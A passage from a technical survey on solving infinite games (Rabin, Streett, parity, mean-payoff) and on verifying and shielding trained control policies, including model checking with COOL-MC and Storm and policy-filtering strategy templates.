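If the engineer had assumed that the robot reaches the goal infinitely often, the robot could violate the assumption by parking in the dock, and every strategy would win. Only the environment can violate the conditional version, because it makes the choice at the crossing. A robot that parks doesn't violate this assumption, and it loses because it makes no deliveries.

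The robot's strategy is positional because, under a Rabin objective, the union of two losing sets $X$ and $Y$ is also losing. If the union satisfied some pair, it would contain a vertex of $F$ and none of $E$. That vertex lies in $X$ or $Y$, and the set containing it would satisfy the pair on its own. So every set has at most one largest losing subset, which means that a controller node in the tree has at most one child and the controller needs no memory. The environment has a Streett objective in the same game and may need a lot of memory. Hausmann, Jurdzinski and Piterman (2026) point out in *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* that debugging an unrealizable Rabin specification means solving a Streett game, because an engineer needs the environment's winning strategy to know why the specification is unrealizable.

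### How hard each game is

The table gives the largest number of memory states each player may need and the complexity of deciding who wins. The last row covers *Emerson–Lei* objectives, which are Muller objectives written as logical formulas about which of $c$ colours recur.

| Objective | Memory, controller | Memory, environment | Deciding who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 1 | in NP and in coNP |
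| Rabin, $k$ pairs | 1 | $k!$ | NP-complete |
| Streett, $k$ pairs | $k!$ | 1 | coNP-complete |
| Muller, all winning sets listed | $n \cdot n!$ | $n \cdot n!$ | polynomial |
| Emerson–Lei, $c$ colours | $c!$ | $c!$ | PSPACE-complete |

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. A positional strategy is such a proof. For a Rabin game, the proof that the controller wins lists its choice at each vertex, and a program checks the closed loop. For a Streett game, the environment's positional strategy proves that the controller loses. Parity games have short proofs of both kinds.

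A reduction from the satisfiability problem for logical formulas (SAT) shows why Rabin games are hard. The reduction turns a formula into an arena where, in each of infinitely many rounds, the environment picks a clause and the controller answers with one of its literals (a variable or its negation). Each literal has a Rabin pair in which $F$ is that literal's vertex and $E$ is the vertex of its negation. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the controller always answers with a literal that is true under the assignment. Some literal then recurs and its negation never appears, so that literal's pair holds. If the formula is unsatisfiable, any positional strategy must pick a variable for one clause and its negation for another. The environment can alternate between those two clauses, so that both literals recur and no pair holds. Since positional strategies suffice for the controller in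 Rabin games, the controller wins exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

How hard a Muller game is to solve depends on how the engineer writes the objective. Horn proved in 2008 that a polynomial-time algorithm exists if the input lists every winning set, but that list can be very long. The requirement that both dock and crossing recur can be written as a one-line formula or, in the seven-vertex arena, as a list of 32 sets. In an arena with 100 vertices, the list would have $2^{98}$ sets, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$.

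### Quasi-polynomial time and universal trees

In 2017 Calude and colleagues showed how to solve parity games with $n$ vertices in *quasi-polynomial* time, where the exponent of $n$ grows only logarithmically with the number of different priorities. Hausmann and colleagues explain that all known methods of this kind rely on universal trees. A winning strategy in a parity game comes with a ranking of the vertices, called a progress measure, that places each vertex at a leaf of an ordered tree. This tree has at most $n$ leaves, and its depth $k$ is about half the number of different priorities. Since the right tree isn't known in advance, the solver searches in a single *universal* tree that contains all the possible ones. The obvious universal tree has $n^k$ leaves, but there are others with only about $n^{\log k}$. For a game with 16 different priorities, the exponent falls from 8 to 3 plus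 a constant.

The same saving is possible inside the recursion. The regions that a call assigns to $Q$ are disjoint, so at most one of them can contain more than half of the vertices. Most recursive calls can therefore search only for regions with at most half of the vertices, and each level needs only one call that searches for a region of any size.

Hausmann and colleagues extended this to objectives that need memory, where many researchers had thought universal trees were of no use. To find a strategy for a Streett game, earlier algorithms first turned it into a parity game with $k!$ copies of each vertex, one for each memory state, and then looked for a tree large enough for all the copies. The new algorithm uses a tree for the original $n$ vertices and takes

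$$O(m\,k\log(k)\,k!) \cdot n^{\log k + O(1)}$$

time, which is about $k!$ times faster. For ten pairs, $k!$ is 3.6 million. A factor of $k!$ remains in the bound, so the algorithm still depends on the number of pairs being small. The gain is in computing the strategy. Algorithms could already decide *who* wins a Streett game about this fast, by solving the Rabin game from the environment's side.

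For Emerson–Lei games, the paper saves a factor of $c!$ in the same way, and the strategies use as little memory as the objective allows. It also uses universal trees to bound Zielonka's recursion for these games. The resulting algorithm has a somewhat worse theoretical running time, with an exponent of $2\log(c/2)$ plus a constant, but it handles whole sets of vertices at once and finds both players' winning regions together.

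### Bad worst cases, fast solvers

The original recursion, without the restriction on sizes, takes exponential time on some parity games. Each call can make two more calls on games that are only slightly smaller, and in 2011 Oliver Friedmann built a family of games in which the number of calls grows like the Fibonacci numbers. Researchers then improved attractor-based solvers in several ways, such as by reusing partial results, but a wide range of these solvers still take exponential time on van Dijk's Two Counters game from 2019.

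These games are artificial, and engineers have little reason to worry about them. In van Dijk's earlier comparison with Oink, Zielonka's recursion was among the fastest methods on games from practical verification problems. Such games tend to have few distinct priorities, which keeps the recursion shallow. Quasi-polynomial algorithms have much better worst-case guarantees, but the worst cases rarely come up in practice.

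### Mean-payoff and stochastic games in 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues those on theoretical computer science and related fields, lists a group titled "Quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games". Ordinary parity games already had a quasipolynomial algorithm, so the new results are those for the harder mean-payoff and stochastic games.

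In a *mean-payoff* game, every edge has a numerical payoff, and the controller tries to maximize the long-run average while its opponent tries to minimize it. A parity game becomes a mean-payoff game if each visit to a vertex with number $p$ gives the controller $(-n)^p$. When both players use positional strategies, the play eventually repeats one cycle forever. A cycle has at most $n$ vertices, so if its highest number is $p$, the lower numbers can offset at most $(n-1)n^{p-1}$, which is less than $n^p$. The average is therefore positive exactly when the highest number is even. For the robot, with goal at 2, crash at 3 and the rest at 1, the delivery round earns $49 - 7 - 7 - 7 = 28$, while a wrecked robot earns $-343$ per move.

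Dorfman and Zwick (2026) report in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that, before these results, the fastest algorithms for mean-payoff games either ran in polynomial time only for small edge weights or were randomised and subexponential, which is slower than quasi-polynomial. In a *stochastic* game, some moves are random. An engineer could then give the lift a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on each ride, instead of letting an opponent choose whether it does.

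Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, independently solve simple stochastic games in quasi-polynomial time by a different method. A guess at the value of every vertex is a point in a space with one dimension per vertex. Updating each vertex from its successors gives a new point. With discounted payoffs, this update always brings two guesses closer together, so repeating it leads to the true values, but this can take exponentially many updates. Soleymani and Farina instead keep a cube that contains the solution. In each round, they work out which of the two opposite faces in every dimension they can safely move inwards, and shorten the side by an eighth. Their algorithm works for any update rule that never moves two points further apart, while the OpenAI manuscripts rely on the structure of games.

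Dorfman and Zwick showed that for mean-payoff games, knowing the value of every vertex does not make it easier to find an optimal strategy. They cite a result by Friedmann that the same is true of parity games, even if one player wins from every vertex. Safety games are much easier in this respect, because any move that stays in the winning region is acceptable. Restricting a learned policy for a parity objective requires not only a list of winning vertices but also a strategy, or local rules such as the strategy templates discussed later.

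### Is there a polynomial algorithm for parity games?

*Attractors Is All You Need* (November 2025) announced an algorithm that solves parity games in $O(n^2(n+m))$ time by removing attractors whose winner is certain. If correct, it would make quasi-polynomial algorithms obsolete. Specialists still presented the quasi-polynomial bound as the state of the art in 2026 (Hausmann and colleagues in August, Soleymani and Farina in October), so the announcement is a poor basis for calling the problem solved.

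In November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older polynomial-time guarantees allow more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the input have more digits. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. This result alone does not show that parity games can be solved in polynomial time. Sven Schewe translated them into linear programs in 2009, but the coefficients can have exponentially many digits, and then even a few operations take too long. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra found a polynomial-time translation in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, but it produces semidefinite programs, which are more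 general than linear programs.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a more important result from the same month, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, by Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, had already given a polynomial-time translation into such games from parity games with random moves, which include ordinary parity games as a special case. If Kalai's report is correct, parity games can therefore be solved in polynomial time, by a method that does not build on the 2025 paper. Rabin and Streett games remain hard, since they are NP-complete and coNP-complete respectively.

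### What the refutation of ETH changes for Rabin games

NP-completeness leaves open how fast the running time must grow with the number $k$ of pairs. The running times of the known algorithms for Rabin games contain a factor of $k!$. Until October 2026 this factor seemed close to optimal, because $k!$ is $2^{\Theta(k \log k)}$ and Casares and colleagues had proved in 2024 that no algorithm can decide Rabin games in $2^{o(k \log k)} \cdot n^{O(1)}$ time if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true. Hausmann and colleagues mention a similar lower bound for Emerson–Lei games, which also depends on ETH.

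ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three literals per clause, needs at least $2^{cn}$ time for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. It is false. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in October 2026, and OpenAI's comes with a computer-checked version. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for any fixed clause length, as

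$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

where $m$ is the number of clauses. By the end of November there was already a simpler refutation, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported.

The lower bounds for Rabin and Emerson–Lei games are thus no longer supported, although they may still be true. The factor of $k!$ may therefore be avoidable, but the new SAT algorithm does not remove it. Translating a Rabin game into a formula requires variables for the controller's choice at each vertex, so the running time would grow almost exponentially with the size of the arena. The existing algorithms are exponential only in the number of pairs, which is usually far smaller than the number of vertices.

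## Checking a fixed policy on a finite arena

The recursions search for a winning strategy. A trained policy is already a strategy, so it only needs to be checked, which is much easier. Deciding who wins is NP-complete for Rabin objectives and coNP-complete for Streett objectives, but checking a fixed policy takes polynomial time for both.

### Only the environment still chooses

Fixing a positional policy keeps the edge it picks at each controller vertex and deletes the others. The trained policy's closed loop keeps nine of the arena's twelve edges. Only the environment still has choices, at the crossing and the lift, which have two outgoing edges each. Bertrand and colleagues call this a 1-player game. If the policy has finite memory, each vertex of the closed loop is a pair of an arena vertex and a memory state.

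A program can build the closed loop without anyone understanding the network. It runs the policy at the starting vertex, adds the vertices that can come next, and repeats this for each new vertex until none are left. It runs the network once per reachable vertex, whatever the network's size.

The policy fails if the environment can choose a path that violates the objective. On a finite graph, the vertices that a play visits infinitely often form a *strongly connected* set, meaning each can be reached from every other without leaving the set. Conversely, if a reachable strongly connected set contains at least one edge, the environment can stay in it and visit all its vertices infinitely often. So the policy fails exactly when some reachable set of this kind violates the objective.

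The largest strongly connected sets are the graph's *strongly connected components*, and a program can find them all in linear time. However, checking only whole components can miss a failure. If the robot returns from the junction to the hall instead of taking the lift, its closed loop has the component {hall, crossing, goal, junction}, which contains the goal. But the traffic can keep the robot in the smaller set {hall, crossing}, where it never delivers. A component can have exponentially many such subsets, so the algorithm must avoid trying them all.

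### Searching for a bad component

Take a Rabin objective with pairs $(E_i, F_i)$. A strongly connected set is bad for the policy if, for every pair, it either contains no vertex of $F_i$ or contains some vertex of $E_i$. The search works as follows:

1. Compute the strongly connected components of the reachable closed loop. Discard single vertices without a self-loop.
2. For a component $C$, list the pairs for which $C$ contains a vertex of $F_i$ but none of $E_i$. If there are none, $C$ is bad and the policy fails.
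3. Otherwise, delete the $F_i$ vertices of the listed pairs from $C$, compute the components of what remains, and treat each of them in the same way.
4. If the search runs out of components without finding a bad one, the policy satisfies the objective.

The deletions are safe because any set inside $C$ that contains a deleted vertex has a vertex of $F_i$ and none of $E_i$, so it satisfies the objective. Every round deletes at least one vertex, so there are at most $n$ rounds, each taking roughly linear time.

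The earlier objective with an assumption about the traffic had the pairs ({goal}, {crossing}) and (∅, {goal}). For the trained policy, the search discards the dock and examines three components:

| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| hall, crossing | has the crossing but not the goal: delete crossing, no loop remains |
| goal, junction, lift | has the goal, and the second $E$ is empty: delete goal, no loop remains |
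| crash | has neither crossing nor goal: bad |

The counterexample is the path dock, hall, crossing, goal, junction, lift, crash, where the robot then stays forever. If the policy instead sends the robot from the junction back to the hall, the search deletes the goal and then the crossing. It finds no bad component, so this policy passes when the robot starts at the dock.

Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs*, use this search to find a path that *satisfies* a Streett objective. This is the same problem, because the environment has a Streett objective when the controller has a Rabin objective. A component they call good is therefore bad for the policy. Their faster version updates the components after each deletion instead of recomputing them. Its expected running time is proportional to $m + b$, up to logarithmic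 factors, where $b$ is the total size of the sets in the pairs.

For each pair $(R, G)$ in a Streett objective, the program deletes the vertices of $G$ and looks for a remaining component that has a loop and contains a vertex of $R$. With the pair ({crossing}, {goal}), deleting the goal leaves the component {hall, crossing}, so the trained policy fails. This takes $O(km)$ time for $k$ pairs. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2016) shows that, on dense graphs, no algorithm that avoids fast matrix multiplication can do much better, unless such an algorithm can multiply Boolean matrices in much less than cubic time. This bound doesn't depend on ETH, unlike the lower bound for solving Rabin games.

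These bounds depend on the size of the closed loop, which can be much larger than the arena. If a policy for a Streett objective uses $k!$ memory states, the closed loop may have $k!$ copies of each vertex.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related method for LTL specifications, which model checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV use. They translate the negation of the formula into a Büchi automaton, take its product with the system, and search for a reachable cycle through an accepting state. The automaton can be nondeterministic, because a single accepting run is enough to prove a violation. Its size is at most exponential in the length of the formula, whereas the deterministic automaton needed for a game can be doubly exponential.

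### What solving the game adds

The trained policy's original specification was to deliver infinitely often and never crash. A component search finds two ways to violate it. The lift can break down with the robot inside, or traffic can turn the robot back at the crossing forever. Each counterexample is a path followed by a loop. The closed-loop system doesn't show whether another policy could have avoided them.

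The solved games show whether retraining could remove each violation. The junction is in the controller's winning region for safety, so the crash is due to the policy and retraining could prevent it. The environment wins the delivery game from every position, so retraining cannot remove the second violation.

The winning region also shows how late an engineer can repair the policy. Replacing it while the robot is at the junction can still keep the robot safe, but no replacement can guarantee the robot's safety once it is in the lift.

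### The local test and its failure for liveness

Once the winning region is known, an even simpler test is to run the policy at every controller vertex in the region and check whether its move stays inside. The test involves no paths or cycles, and a program can check the vertices in any order. A later section applies the test to continuous regions, where listing the vertices is impossible.

Passing this test proves that a policy is safe. The winning region is a trap for the environment, and a policy that passes doesn't leave it either, so the play never reaches a bad vertex. The trained policy fails at the junction because the lift is outside the region.

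For liveness, passing proves much less. Suppose the robot should try the crossing infinitely often. The winning region is the same five vertices as for safety. A policy that stays at the dock whenever it is there, and otherwise moves from hall to dock and from junction to hall, passes because all its moves stay in the region. But a robot that starts at the dock never tries the crossing, and from the other four vertices it eventually reaches the dock and stays there. The policy therefore loses from all five vertices, although the controller can win from each of them.

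The problem is that each move only preserves the possibility of winning. However long a robot waits at the dock, it can still go to the crossing later. The component search catches the mistake because the dock's self-loop is a component without the crossing.

If a policy fails the test by leaving the winning region at a vertex that the play can reach, the environment can win from there whatever the policy does afterwards. The earlier moves can't prevent this when the objective depends only on which vertices recur, because such objectives ignore any finite beginning of the play.

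A stricter local test could require every move to take the robot to a lower attractor stage until it reaches the crossing. Passing this test proves liveness, but the test also rejects policies that waste a move and then continue toward the crossing. The certificates discussed later are more flexible versions of this test.

### Model checkers for trained policies

Most published experiments use a random environment and model the system as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), an arena in which the environment's moves have fixed probabilities. Fixing the policy removes the remaining choices and leaves a *Markov chain*. With probability 1, a play in a finite Markov chain eventually enters a component with no way out and visits all of its vertices infinitely often, so only those components matter in the long run.

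Suppose the traffic lets the robot through half the time and the lift breaks down on one ride in a thousand. Under the trained policy, the crash is the only component the robot cannot leave, so it crashes with probability 1, after a thousand lift rides on average. If it returns from the junction to the hall instead, it keeps delivering forever with probability 1, because being turned back forever has probability 0. Both results hold whatever the exact odds, as long as they are not zero.

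*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that builds a trained policy's Markov chain state by state. The tool passes the chain to Storm, a model checker that computes probabilities numerically over the whole chain instead of estimating them from simulations. An engineer can check, for example, whether a robot reaches its goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99.

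Three case studies from 2026 apply the tool to larger problems. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, checked a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. Another paper titled *COOL-MC* (2026) covers the maintenance of three bridges. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines treatment decisions in intensive care. The table compares the full models with the parts that the trained policies can reach.

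| Benchmark | States, full model | States, policy | Transitions, full model | Transitions, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118.6 million | 29.3 million |
| Collision avoidance, 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 212.0 million | 52.4 million |
| Collision avoidance, 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 359.8 million | 89.2 million |
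| Platelets | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20.4 million | 41,987 |
| Bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50.9 million | 227,468 |
| Sepsis | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |

Fixing the policy shrinks some models much more than others. The platelet policy reaches less than 1% of the states in its model. In the collision avoidance model, an agent has to avoid two obstacles on a 10×10 grid, and the million states are all the possible placements of the three. Fixing the policy there removes about three quarters of the transitions but none of the states.

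That made it possible to check the 10×10 grid. Storm ran out of memory on the full model, but on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, COOL-MC built the policy's chain in 52 minutes and checked it in 4. The 11×11 grid took 65 minutes to build and 5 to check. For 12×12, the tool finished building after 110 minutes, but the check failed. A bigger computer could handle larger grids, but it would still hit a limit, since doubling the side of the grid multiplies the number of states by 64. The bridge policy's 27,856 states took only 51 seconds in total.

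In the three case studies, Storm could also solve the full model, which shows how much of each policy's failure probability a better policy could avoid. The platelet policy has a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps, or 100 days, since each day has one step for the order and one for the demand. The best possible policy has a risk of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, so nearly all of the 2.9% is avoidable. The trained bridge policy has a 3.55% probability of letting a bridge fail within 20 years, while the lowest achievable probability is zero.

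The sepsis policy, by contrast, performs as well as any policy can in the model. Patients survive with probability 87.51%, compared with 63.3% under the worst policy. Some bad events are unavoidable, and at least 52.74% of patients have low blood pressure at some point under any treatment. The policy's optimal survival rate is not very surprising, because it first learned to imitate an optimal policy, and further training replaced every suboptimal action. Gross also found that it relies mostly on the previous fluid dose and much less on the patient's condition. The guarantee applies to a model with 716 clusters of patient conditions, and a policy that relies so heavily on the previous dose could do worse on patients whom the clusters describe badly.

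Sometimes the policy's input is uncertain. If a taxi's sensor can't distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, COOL-MC can allow every action the policy would choose at any of them. The closed loop then still contains choices, and Storm computes the best and worst case over them.

### Language models as policies and as their authors

The same construction works when the policy is a language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state in a prompt, read an action from the answer, and fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. They tested five small open models on three tasks, and the completed checks covered between 4 and 691 states.

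One task is to cross a frozen lake, a slippery 4×4 grid with holes in the ice. Four of the five models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but like the parked robot, it stayed safe by not going far. Its policy reached only four positions, and the goal is six moves from the start, so it can't have reached the goal.

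Running the language models took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, needed more than four hours for the lake's 17 states, and on a stock-trading task it hit the five-hour limit. The trained networks took at most a few seconds on any task.

A successor paper, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, November 2026), avoids this problem by using the language model only once, to write the policy. The model writes all the weights of a small neural network, with no training, and Storm checks the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote policies for the lake, a taxi and a stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network they produced achieved the highest possible probability of success.

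These experiments also show that the share of optimal moves is a poor measure of whether a policy meets its requirement. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states, yet they completed both their jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome. In another run, the taxi was never to carry a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel before finishing its jobs. The first network met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then corrected the network's moves using a list of optimal actions, which raised the share of optimal moves from 37.9% to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One more round, with feedback from Storm, repaired the policy.

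Even if 100% of a policy's actions are optimal, the policy may never reach its goal. An action counts as optimal if the best probability of reaching the goal is still achievable afterwards, so waiting can be optimal every time, as it is for the robot at the dock.

Gross also tested six taxi networks, written and verified for two jobs, on a third job. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Both failures occurred after the second job, in states that the original check did not need to cover.

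COOL-MC can handle a network of any size. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extended it to policies that choose their actions at random, but the method still requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory. An engineer can get around the last restriction by including the relevant history in the state, which makes the model larger. This only works if the engineer knows which part of the history the policy uses and that part takes finitely many values.

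## Restricting a learned policy with shields and strategy templates

The trained policy fails its safety check only on the move from junction to lift. Retraining the network might fix that but break something else, so an engineer may prefer to filter the network's moves while it runs instead. For a safety objective, the solved game already contains the best possible filter. An objective such as endless deliveries needs a more elaborate one.

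### The safety shield

To build a *safety shield*, an engineer solves the safety game and stores, for every controller vertex in the winning region, the moves that stay in the region. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) describes the result as a lookup table of permitted actions. At run time, the shield checks each move the policy proposes against the table, passes on permitted moves unchanged, and replaces any other move with a permitted one. In the robot's winning region, the table leaves out only the edge from junction to lift, so the shield intervenes only when the policy proposes that move, and it sends the robot to the hall instead.

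Any shielded policy passes the local test from the previous section, which is enough to prove safety. The shield always permits at least one move because the region is a trap for the environment. The policy can therefore be a black box of any size and, unlike the policies that COOL-MC checks, can have memory that nobody knows about.

The shield needs to know the current vertex. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to controllers that observe the state with a delay, and tests shields for collision avoidance in driving simulators. A shield stored as a lookup table also needs a finite arena, so later sections cover shields over unbounded data and shields on grids.

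### Why liveness has no such table

This shield is the *most permissive* possible. Every move it forbids leads to a vertex from which the environment can force a crash. A strategy that wins the safety game from the whole region never makes such a move, so the shield never overrides a safe policy.

Now suppose the robot has to try the crossing infinitely often. A strategy can wait at the dock any finite number of times before setting off and still win. A table that permits all these strategies must always permit another wait, so it also permits waiting forever, which loses. A table that forbids waiting after the millionth time is correct, but it excludes a winning strategy that waits once more. So this objective has no most permissive table, even if the table may depend on the whole history. The local test failed for liveness for the same reason.

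### Strategy templates

A way out is to add conditions on what happens in the long run. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, use three kinds of condition on the controller's edges:

- The controller never uses an *unsafe* edge.
- It uses a *co-live* edge only finitely often.
- A *live group* is a set of edges. If the play visits the starting vertices of the group infinitely often, the controller uses edges from the group infinitely often.

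Together these conditions form a *strategy template*. The template is winning if every strategy that obeys it wins from every vertex of the winning region.

For a robot that has to keep trying the crossing, the template has one unsafe edge, from junction to lift, and two live groups. One group contains only the edge from dock to hall, and the other only the edge from hall to crossing. The robot may wait at the dock or turn back from the hall as often as it likes, provided it doesn't do so forever. If it must also eventually stop returning to the dock, the edge from hall to dock becomes co-live.

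The live groups come out of a slightly modified attractor computation, which starts from the target and works inside the winning region:

1. Add every vertex whose edges all lead into the current set, whoever owns it, and repeat until there are no more. Nobody has to make a choice at these vertices.
2. Find the controller's vertices outside the set that have an edge into it. Make those edges a live group and add the vertices to the set.
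3. Go back to step 1 until the set covers the winning region.

The construction starts from the crossing and adds the hall first, whose edge to the crossing forms one live group. It then adds the junction and the goal, where there is no choice because the lift is outside the region. The dock is added last and gives the other live group. The template requires progress again and again, but not at every move as an ordinary attractor strategy would.

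In the worst case, computing a template takes no longer than solving the game. It takes $O(m)$ time for safety games, $O(nm)$ for Büchi and co-Büchi games, and about $n^d$ for parity games with priorities up to $d$, the same as the original recursion. An engineer without a trained policy can also turn the template into a controller in $O(m)$ time by deleting the unsafe and co-live edges and rotating through the remaining edges at each vertex.

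Templates can exclude some winning strategies. Suppose the hall also had a back door straight to the goal, and the robot had to deliver infinitely often. The algorithm would make the back door a live group. A robot that tries the crossing first and uses the back door only when traffic turns it back would always deliver. But if traffic always lets it through, it never uses the back door and so violates the template. As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, an older kind of template captures every winning strategy, but it is more complicated and takes more computation.

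In return, the simpler templates are easy to combine. To make the robot visit both the dock and the crossing infinitely often, the engineer computes a template for each and merges them. Under the merged template, the robot must keep using both edges out of the hall, which takes the one bit of memory that this objective needs. If a third objective requires the robot to eventually stop returning to the dock, the edge from hall to dock is both co-live and the only member of a live group. The algorithm handles this conflict by requiring the play to eventually leave the hall for good, then solves the games again. Here it correctly finds that the robot can't win from any vertex, because the objectives contradict each other. In other cases this repair could discard vertices from which the controller can win, so the method is incomplete, but it returned the full winning region in each of 1,400 benchmark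 games.

### Shielding a policy that acts at random

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) turns strategy templates into shields for trained policies. Many reinforcement learning algorithms produce a policy that assigns a probability to each action and then draws one. A shield can therefore intervene gently, by changing these probabilities, and more forcefully only if the policy keeps failing to meet the template's requirements.

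The shield keeps a counter $c_a$ for each co-live action $a$, which records how often the policy has taken it. For each live group $H$ it keeps a counter $c_H$ of the visits to the group's starting states since the policy last used the group. If the policy gives action $a$ the probability $\mu(a)$, the shield first computes the weight

$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, c_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live} \\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, c_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

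It then sets negative weights to zero, rescales the rest to sum to 1, removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold $\theta$, and rescales again. The enforcement parameter $\gamma$ controls how fast the pressure builds. An operator can change $\gamma$ while the system runs, for instance when a robot's battery is low and the robot must reach the charger soon.

Suppose the policy waits at the dock with probability 0.9 and leaves with probability 0.1, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.05$. After eight waits in a row, the weight for leaving has risen to 0.9, so the robot is as likely to leave as to stay. After 170 waits, the probability of staying has dropped to 0.05, so the threshold removes waiting as an option and the robot has to leave. With $\gamma = 1$, this happens after 17 waits. Whatever the policy's own probabilities, the robot can't wait more than $(1/\theta - 1)/\gamma$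 times in a row, which is 190 for $\gamma = 0.1$. A co-live action disappears after about $1/\gamma$ uses.

Without the threshold, the robot would leave with probability 1 but could in principle wait forever. Anand and colleagues prove that, with the threshold, every run of the shielded policy obeys the template, so any run that starts in the winning region satisfies the objective.

Rescaling can fail when a policy is deterministic. The trained robot takes the lift from the junction with probability 1, so when the shield sets that probability to zero, no positive weight is left to rescale. Giving every action a tiny probability beforehand fixes this, because the edge to the hall then remains as the only choice after the shield blocks the lift.

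The engineer can compute the template from the transition graph without knowing the probabilities on it. The shielded policy satisfies the objective on every run if the engineer models the environment's random moves as an opponent's, and with probability 1 if they stay random. For the robot, no template for deliveries exists when traffic is modeled as an opponent, but when traffic is random, the template for trying the crossing is also a template for deliveries.

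### What the shield costs in reward

A policy has usually learned to collect some reward, and the shield can reduce how much it collects. Anand and colleagues show that this loss can be made arbitrarily small for suitable $\gamma$ and $\theta$, under conditions that depend on how the policy values future reward.

If later rewards count for less and less (a *discounted* reward), the controller must be able to win from every state. A small $\gamma$ then barely changes the early part of the run, where most of the reward is earned, and the shield can satisfy the objective afterwards.

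If the policy maximises its average reward over an infinite run, the states must also form a single strongly connected component, so that the robot can visit the target and return to the reward. This covers Büchi objectives, but for parity objectives the controller must also be able to get from every odd-numbered state to a higher even-numbered one.

The trained robot doesn't meet these conditions, because its arena contains the lift and the crash. If its reward depends on riding the lift, no choice of $\gamma$ will preserve that reward, because the shield forbids the ride. The paper recommends confining training to the winning region and adding the shield for liveness later.

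Anand and colleagues point out an odd consequence of the conditions for the average reward. In a strongly connected component, a policy that gives every action a positive probability visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, so it satisfies the Büchi objective even without a shield. The time between visits may be extremely long, though, so in practice the shield mostly makes visits more frequent.

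They measured this frequency in experiments on 383 generated square grids with random walls and sides of 5 to 13 cells. They trained a policy on each grid to maximise its average reward, then required it to visit a target region infinitely often as well. The target was far from the reward in 189 grids and close to it in 194. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. For comparison, they also ran the same policies with some random actions mixed in.

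At a similar average reward, the shielded robots visited the target much more often. Adding randomness never raised the frequency of visits above a very low level, because the randomized robots wandered and found the target by accident. A higher $\gamma$ brought more visits but less reward, and the robots lost more reward per added visit when the target was far away.

Random wandering is a weak baseline. The two most closely related shielding tools weren't accessible, so there is no comparison with an earlier shield. The largest grid has only 169 cells, and the grid experiments measured no objective more complicated than Büchi. The theorem covers far more than the experiments do, although a guarantee depends on the theorem rather than the experiments.

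Another test used a simulated lunar lander whose policy had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. The shield was meant to make it land on the pad. The researchers divided the continuous state space into a grid, so the theorem applies to the grid. Whether it also holds for the lander depends on how well the grid represents the physics. They published recordings of landings with and without the shield, but their main text gives no success rate.

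### Allowing a small probability of failure

Some tasks can't be completed with probability 1, or only with unreasonable sacrifices. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, combine templates with a risk budget. They give each state a number between 0 and 1 that is an upper bound on the probability of ever leaving a safe region from that state. States outside the region get 1. The controller may choose any mix of actions under which this number does not rise on average. If the number starts at no more than $1-\lambda$, the play stays in the region with probability at least $\lambda$. A template then handles the parity objective inside the region.

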